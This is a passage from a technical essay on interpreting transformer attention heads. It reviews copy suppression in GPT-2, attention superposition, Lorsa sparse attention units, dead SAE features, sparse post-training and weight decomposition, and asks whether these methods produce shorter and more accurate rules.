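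Another useful control would be to give each head its own average attention pattern, which is the same for every text. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, did this with BERT and two related models, training a small classifier on top for each task. Replacing half of the heads in this way cost little or nothing, and replacing all of them lowered performance by 8% on average. For one model, the table compares this with deleting every head:

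| Task (RoBERTa base) | Original attention | Fixed averages | All heads deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Judging sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Judging grammaticality | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

A fixed attention pattern, which doesn't depend on the words in the text, easily beats deleting the head. Any program that amounts to "attend to the previous token" or "attend to the first token" could do the same. The results may not carry over to GPT-2 or Llama, and the stronger models in the study lost more. Still, Hayes, Li and Andreas report no fixed-pattern control, so it is unclear how much their programs gain from responding to the words.

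Deleting a head can also be misleading, because other heads may compensate for its absence. *Copy Suppression*, the 2023 study of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, examined this in the task about John and Mary. After the researchers removed the heads that copy the right name, some later heads copied it more strongly and others suppressed it less. A head can therefore matter to the task even if deleting it barely reduces performance. The same compensation could hide the errors of a bad program, so a small drop in performance after replacing a head doesn't prove that the program describes it accurately.

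### Where a head looks and what it copies

Each program replaces only a head's attention weights and leaves its value and output matrices unchanged. It therefore describes where the head attends, but not what it copies or which output feature results. Friedman and colleagues found 2,048 output features for a head, and even a perfect program for that head would describe none of them.

Attention can also be a poor guide to whether a head does anything. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 ways to identify heads that contribute nothing on a given input. Across 14 models, they could set about 12% of heads to zero while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within 1% of the original. Selecting heads by their attention to the first token identified fewer than 5% of heads. Measuring the size of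 a head's output usually worked better, because a head can spread its attention over several words whose values are all close to zero. A program could reproduce such a head's attention pattern perfectly even though the pattern has no effect on the model's output.

Programs and output features would be easy to combine. One could run a head with its program's attention, pass the output through the SAE and check which features keep their activations. If the riverbank feature still activated in the right places, the program would explain the attention half of its rule. If it stopped activating while the overlap stayed at 0.88, the program would describe only the head's idle state. Neither Friedman and colleagues nor Hayes, Li and Andreas report this test.

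The programs also treat each head in isolation, mapping the text directly to attention weights. At later layers, this skips everything that earlier layers have computed. Probably no program that uses only the words could predict the behavior of the head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended to "a" because that position held information about Zambia. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, instead rewrite an entire transformer as a program in RASP, a family of languages designed to match transformer operations, and then use interventions to find a small part that is sufficient for the task. This often produced simple programs, but only for small transformers trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks.

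### An earlier test of one head's rule

The *Copy Suppression* study had tested a description of a single head much more thoroughly. Its rule for head 10.7 covers both where the head attends and how it changes the prediction. The head attends to an earlier word that the model is already predicting and makes that word less likely. In "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes a second "love" less likely.

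The test removes everything about the head's direct effect on the output that does not follow the rule. The researchers kept what the head took from an earlier word only if the model was already predicting that word strongly, and then only the part that lowers the word's probability. They replaced the rest with its average. If $D$ measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones, the share of the head's effect that the rule explains is

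$$1 - \frac{D(\text{only the rule kept})}{D(\text{whole effect averaged out})}$$

This gives the 76.9% reported for head 10.7. The formula includes the deletion baseline, so a description that does nothing gets no credit for matching a head that does nothing. Hayes, Li and Andreas could score their programs the same way.

Even so, the result depends on the details of the test:

| Test of head 10.7's rule | Share explained |
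|---|---|
| Change in predictions | 76.9% |
| Average change in loss | 82% |
| Average size of the change in loss | 45% |
| Attention recomputed from the rule alone | 25% |
| The same, with fitted adjustments | 61% |

The two loss figures differ so much because the head makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the first figure but add up in the second.

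When the researchers applied the same procedure to other heads in the last three layers, it often preserved more than 50% of their effect, although most of them do not suppress copying. Head 10.7 still scored highest, but part of its 76.9% comes from the test being lenient.

The last two rows of the table come closest to replacing a head with a program. For these, the researchers recalculated the attention to each earlier word using only how strongly the model was predicting that word, and left the head's copying unchanged. The simple version explained 25%. To reach 61%, they also counted related words, such as "prison" for "prisons", and fitted two numbers for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, which adds about 100,000 fitted numbers to a one-sentence rule.

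A Python program that reads only the text would also have to predict the next word, because this head's rule refers to what the model is about to predict.

The study also speculated that such heads may form because the model first learns to copy words too readily and later learns to hold back. The researchers suggested examining models partway through training, which Dahiya and Blondin (2026) have since done with Pythia models in *Copying Before Suppression*. Early in training, these models temporarily prefer the wrong name in the task about John and Mary. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name only 32% of the time. A group of heads was already copying the repeated name, while the head that later suppresses it gave that name less than 1% of its attention.

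Dahiya and Blondin then replaced the suppressing head's weights in the early model with its weights from the end of training. Across three model sizes, this produced 35–68% of the total improvement in the model's preference for the right name. The order of events fits the theory, and it means that a rule that correctly describes a trained head may be wrong for the same head earlier in training.

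## Changing the units so that attention is easier to describe

Some rules may be long because they describe the wrong unit. If two heads share a computation, an exact description of one head can be more complicated than a description of the whole computation. Several research groups have therefore divided attention layers into new units that they hope people can understand one at a time.

### Features that several heads compute together

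Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a layer performs more separate operations than it has heads. The layer would spread one operation over several heads and use each head for several operations, much as a network may store more features than it has dimensions.

This would be a problem for anyone who extracts rules one head at a time. Suppose two heads both write to the riverbank direction. The first attends to "river" from "bank" and "mouth", the second attends to it from "bank" and "ferry", and each contributes 1 when it does. If the feature needs a total above 1.5, it fires only on "bank". The rule extracted from the first head is "[river] … [bank or mouth]", and the rule from the second is "[river] … [bank or ferry]". Each rule describes its own head correctly but is too broad for the feature, and joining them with "or" would wrongly include both "mouth" and "ferry".

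Friedman and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each head, so some of their output features may be fragments of this kind. An SAE trained on a whole layer can find the combined feature, but a rule for it needs a table of attention scores from every head involved.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for attention superposition in an 18-layer model and reported their unfinished work in *Progress on Attention* (2025). They trained "multitoken transcoders", which predict a layer's output from features at earlier positions. Each feature moves to later positions through its own fixed mixture of the heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features also linked seemingly unrelated words more often. The gap is large, but it does not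 directly measure superposition, because a more restricted transcoder would do somewhat worse even without superposition.

The sharing may extend across layers too. An SAE trained jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error. If so, even a rule for a whole layer might describe only part of an operation. Jermyn and colleagues ask readers to treat all these results as preliminary.

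### Thousands of small heads

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced each attention layer with thousands of much smaller heads, or units. Their method is called Lorsa, short for Low-Rank Sparse Attention. A unit reads one direction at the positions it attends to and writes one direction at the current position. Its activation at position $t$ is

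$$z_t^{(u)} = \sum_{i \le t} a^{(u)}_{t,i}\; w_u^\top x_i$$

where $w_u$ is the direction that unit $u$ reads and $a^{(u)}_{t,i}$ is its attention from position $t$ to position $i$. Only the units with the highest activations contribute to the output at each token. The units learn to reproduce the original layer's output from the same input.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
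| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |

The formula has the same form as the one for an output feature of a single head, so one could calculate a unit's value scores and attention scores the same way. The advantage is that a unit can combine contributions from several original heads and still have only one set of attention weights.

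For each unit in Pythia-160M, He and colleagues counted how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of the unit's output. One head was enough for about half of the units. About a quarter needed two heads, an eighth needed three, and an eighth needed more. In the paper's main text, they report that about 25% of units are spread over multiple heads, which fits these numbers only if "multiple" means three or more.

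One unit in layer 5 draws almost equally on two induction heads. It mainly reads features for "you" and "your", and it makes "you" more likely as the next token. On the query side, it responds to words that often come before "you", such as "thank", "with" and "do". On the key side, it responds to features for "the current token is 'you'" and "the previous token is X", where X is one of those words. Its rule is therefore

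[X][you] … [X]

so it fires on "thank" if "thank you" came earlier. As with "WebM", the search that Friedman and colleagues use would probably miss this rule. He and colleagues avoid the problem by identifying the features that affect a unit's queries and keys separately from those that match its value direction. The rule is short only because it contains a variable.

Other units have rules that suit neither a list nor a variable. When Llama 3.1 8B reads "36+62=", three units respond to the first number. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Each condition is easy to state, but listing the tokens for the second would take 30 entries for the numbers below 100.

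Even these rules can become long. Unit 3646 in layer 15 is active in additions if the second number ends in 2, in subtractions if the smaller number ends in 2, in multiplications if the second number is 2 or 12, and in divisions if the second number is 2. An accurate description therefore needs a separate clause for each operation.

He and colleagues also tested whether a language model could describe the units better than SAE features. GPT-4o wrote each description from eight strongly activating passages, then made predictions for four more such passages and four random ones. It predicted either the activation at each token or how much each earlier token contributed. The second task tests the key side of a description, which ordinary simulation scoring leaves out. Across 24 comparisons in Pythia-160M, each with 100 units and 100 features, the units scored significantly higher in six, lower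 in three, and tied in 15. About one of the 24 would be significant by chance, so the units have at most a slight advantage. Scores for both fell in deeper layers.

### How many dimensions the QK part needs

He and colleagues wanted each unit to have a one-dimensional QK circuit, which would compare a single query direction with a single key direction. This would be close to a rule with one pair of features. But reconstruction became much worse when they used fewer than 64 dimensions, the size of an original head in Pythia-160M, even with the same total number of parameters. They take this as a sign that the QK part of an attention operation may need many dimensions.

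Induction needs more than one dimension. The "you" unit has to match "thank" with "thank" and "with" with "with", but not "thank" with "with", and a single dimension cannot distinguish many words. Some of the dimensions may also be needed for position, since rotary embeddings rotate queries and keys two dimensions at a time.

To save resources, Lorsa has each group of 64 units in Pythia share one QK circuit, and He and colleagues acknowledge that such a group closely resembles an ordinary head with sparse outputs. The QK circuits Lorsa learns are also only modestly better than those of the original heads. Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained when it learned QK weights from scratch, compared with 12.4% when it used the original heads' weights and kept them fixed.

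Jermyn and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to reproduce heads' attention patterns as a sum of pairs, each with one query direction and one key direction. They struggled to get a good match with few active pairs. Roughly a thousand induction pairs accounted for nearly all of the match, and adding more did not improve it. The pairs were often easy to interpret, such as one for surnames and another for syllables in words that start with C or K. But the researchers suspect that no reasonable number of such pairs can reproduce attention faithfully, and they moved on to pairs with several dimensions.

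These results make it less likely that one-pair rules will be enough, however one divides the layer. A readable rule could still be short, because a phrase like "the same word as before" can cover many dimensions at once.

### A unit from Llama Scope 2

In April 2026, OpenMOSS, the Fudan University team behind Lorsa, released Llama Scope 2, which applies Lorsa to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. It uses about 16,000 units per layer, with 64 active at a time. The release also includes transcoders for the MLPs, so interpretable parts replace both the attention and MLP layers (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*).

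Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone enter a prompt and see a graph of the active parts. For each Lorsa unit in the graph, it lists the individual features and the query-key pairs that contribute most to the unit's attention. QK attributions give the same kind of information for whole heads, but a Lorsa unit copies only one direction, so there is less to explain. The list of contributions to a unit's attention still applies only to the prompt entered.

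Unit 16028 in layer 27, the last layer, has the label "say ic" on Neuronpedia. One text that activates it contains "SOCIOECONOM- IC, GENDER,", where a hyphen splits the first word. From the label and this text, one could write the rule "fires on a word fragment that 'ic' would complete". This is only half of an attention rule, because it has no key. There are at least two ways to complete it:

- The unit may attend to an earlier "socioeconomic" and copy its ending. The rule would then be "[X][ic] … [X]", with the same form as the rule for "you".
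- It may attend to the earlier pieces of the same word. The rule would then be closer to "[socio] … [econom]", with a separate pair for each word that ends in "ic".

The query-key pairs should distinguish between the two rules. A key feature for "the previous token is 'econom'" would support the first, and a key feature for the start of a long word would support the second. The label alone cannot distinguish them because it describes what the unit promotes but not when it fires. Labels on other units in the layer, such as "say Chinese" and "say 'lp'", have the same limitation. Neuronpedia also shows no score for the "lp" label.

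### Why so many attention features are dead

He and colleagues found that most of their Lorsa units never became active, and that attention SAEs have the same problem. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, trace this to the shape of the data. They measure how many dimensions a set of vectors really uses with the effective rank,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

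where $p_k$ is the $k$-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four has 70% of the total and the others have 10% each, the effective rank is about 2.6.

The effective rank of attention outputs was about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The gap appeared in several model families and on different kinds of text. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 39.1% of the dimensions were enough to recover over 99% of the loss that the attention output accounts for, while MLP outputs needed 95.3%. Much of the compression comes from the output matrix $W_O$. Friedman and colleagues' SAEs read each head's output before $W_O$, so the finding may apply less strongly to them.

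An SAE usually starts with feature directions chosen at random from the whole space. If the data occupy only part of that space, many of these directions may match the data too poorly to become active, and training never improves these "dead" features. Wang and colleagues therefore projected the initial directions onto the dimensions that the data use most. They also used SparseAdam, an optimiser that updates only the parameters in use at each step. Together, these changes reduced the share of dead features from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with a million features for Llama 3.1 8B.

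The fix makes training less wasteful, but dead features never needed rules. Live features might become easier to describe if a broad one splits into several narrow ones, though there would then be more rules to read. Wang and colleagues report better reconstruction, which does not show whether this happens.

### Training a model to attend to fewer words

Another option is to change the model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* adds a gate to every link between two positions. The gate is randomly open or closed, and the query and key determine the probability:

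$$g_{t,i} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_t^\top k_i)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The head multiplies its usual attention weight by $g_{t,i}$, so a closed gate blocks all information from that position. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss at a chosen target.

After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention links and OLMo-7B used 0.44%. In a 64-token passage, 0.22% is about five links per head. The targets allowed slightly lower quality, with loss rising from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 for OLMo.

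The circuits for particular tasks also became smaller. On a task that involves copying a sequence of letters, nine heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across the tasks tested, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. In ten attribution graphs for GPT-2, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs on average to explain 90% of the influence of one feature on another.

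These are pairs of positions in one text, but a rule consists of pairs of features. Many features may be active at each position, so one surviving link could still need a long explanation. Absence rules would probably remain necessary too, because a distractor still reduces the attention available to other words when the gates act after the softmax.

### Splitting the weight matrices

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* leaves the model as it is and divides up its weights. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

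$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each part reads one direction and writes one direction, and a part of $W_Q$ or $W_K$ can span all the heads in a layer. Training favours sets of parts in which only a few matter on any one input. Removing any combination of the others should barely change the model's output, even if an adversarial search chooses the most damaging combination.

The researchers applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Of about 10,000 live parts, 205 mattered at an average position. One attention layer had only 15 live query parts and 48 live key parts, which makes 720 possible pairs for all six heads, few enough that a person could look through them. One head of GPT-2 small has about 604 million pairs of input features. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the four-layer model is tiny and the strength of each pair also varies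 with the head and the distance between the words.

Some of these pairs read like rules. One query part responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", and one key part responds to "it". Together they form the skip-gram rule "[it] … [linking verb]". The query part is active on most linking verbs, but it usually affects the output only if "it", "there" or "here" came earlier. The verb often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, so the skip-gram rule describes this behaviour better than a grammatical label such as "detector for phrases like 'it is'".

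Most attention in this layer involves a pair of query and key parts in which at least one is active almost everywhere. One such pair makes several heads attend to recent tokens, whatever they are. When the researchers removed its query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had shown it. A rule for this pair would need only a condition on the distance between tokens.

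The study also shows how much the apparent length of an explanation depends on the test. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". The researchers searched for the smallest set of parts that preserves this prediction:

| Requirement | Parts kept | Probability of "her" with only these parts | Probability under adversarial removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works when all other parts are absent | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
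| Also survives adversarial removal | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six parts only partly explain why the model predicts "her". One path carries the femaleness of "princess", and the other detects a verb that an object pronoun could follow. The six leave out the parts that suppress other predictions, which lets the adversarial search remove some of those parts and keep others. Even the larger set is incomplete, since the probability under adversarial removal falls below the original 0.586.

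According to the study, this weakness probably affects any method that looks for a small circuit without adversarial tests. The circuits in the sparse GPT-2 and OLMo models come from such a method, so they may make the computation look simpler than it is. Short lists of feature pairs could have the same problem.

### Are the rules any shorter or more accurate?

| Approach | What it describes | Main evidence of improvement |
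|---|---|---|
| Lorsa and Llama Scope 2 | An approximation of the original attention layers | Descriptions about as accurate as those of SAE features |
| New starting directions for SAEs | The original attention outputs | Far fewer dead features |
| Sparse post-training | A retrained model | Fewer heads and links per task |
| Weight-matrix decomposition | The original weights | Few active parts per token |

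None of these results shows that rules became shorter, or that their precision or coverage improved on new text. The closest evidence is the GPT-4o test of Lorsa units, which used new passages, but it scored free-text descriptions rather than rules and mostly ended in ties. The main results for the other three approaches measure other things.

Lorsa would be the easiest to test. One could extract feature pairs for its units and for ordinary SAE features in the same model, using the same input SAE, and count how many pairs each needs to reach a given F1 score on ordinary text. The test should also count the rules needed for a whole layer, because a method that turns one rule with 100 pairs into 100 rules with one pair each shortens every rule but leaves the reader with just as many pairs to read. Lorsa might do this, since each of its units copies only one direction. Jermyn and colleagues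 found no typical number of directions per attention behaviour, as groups of features that move through the same heads came in all sizes, so some behaviours may need one unit and others hundreds.

Any shorter rules obtained through sparse post-training would describe the sparse model, not the original. The sparse GPT-2 predicts text almost as well as the original, but the drop from 61 heads to nine on the copying task suggests that training changed how it does so. Scoring the sparse model's rules on the original would show how many still hold. The difference would matter much less if people used the sparse model in place of the original. Lorsa leaves the original weights unchanged, but its rules also need to be checked against the original model, because its units could produce similar outputs in a different way.
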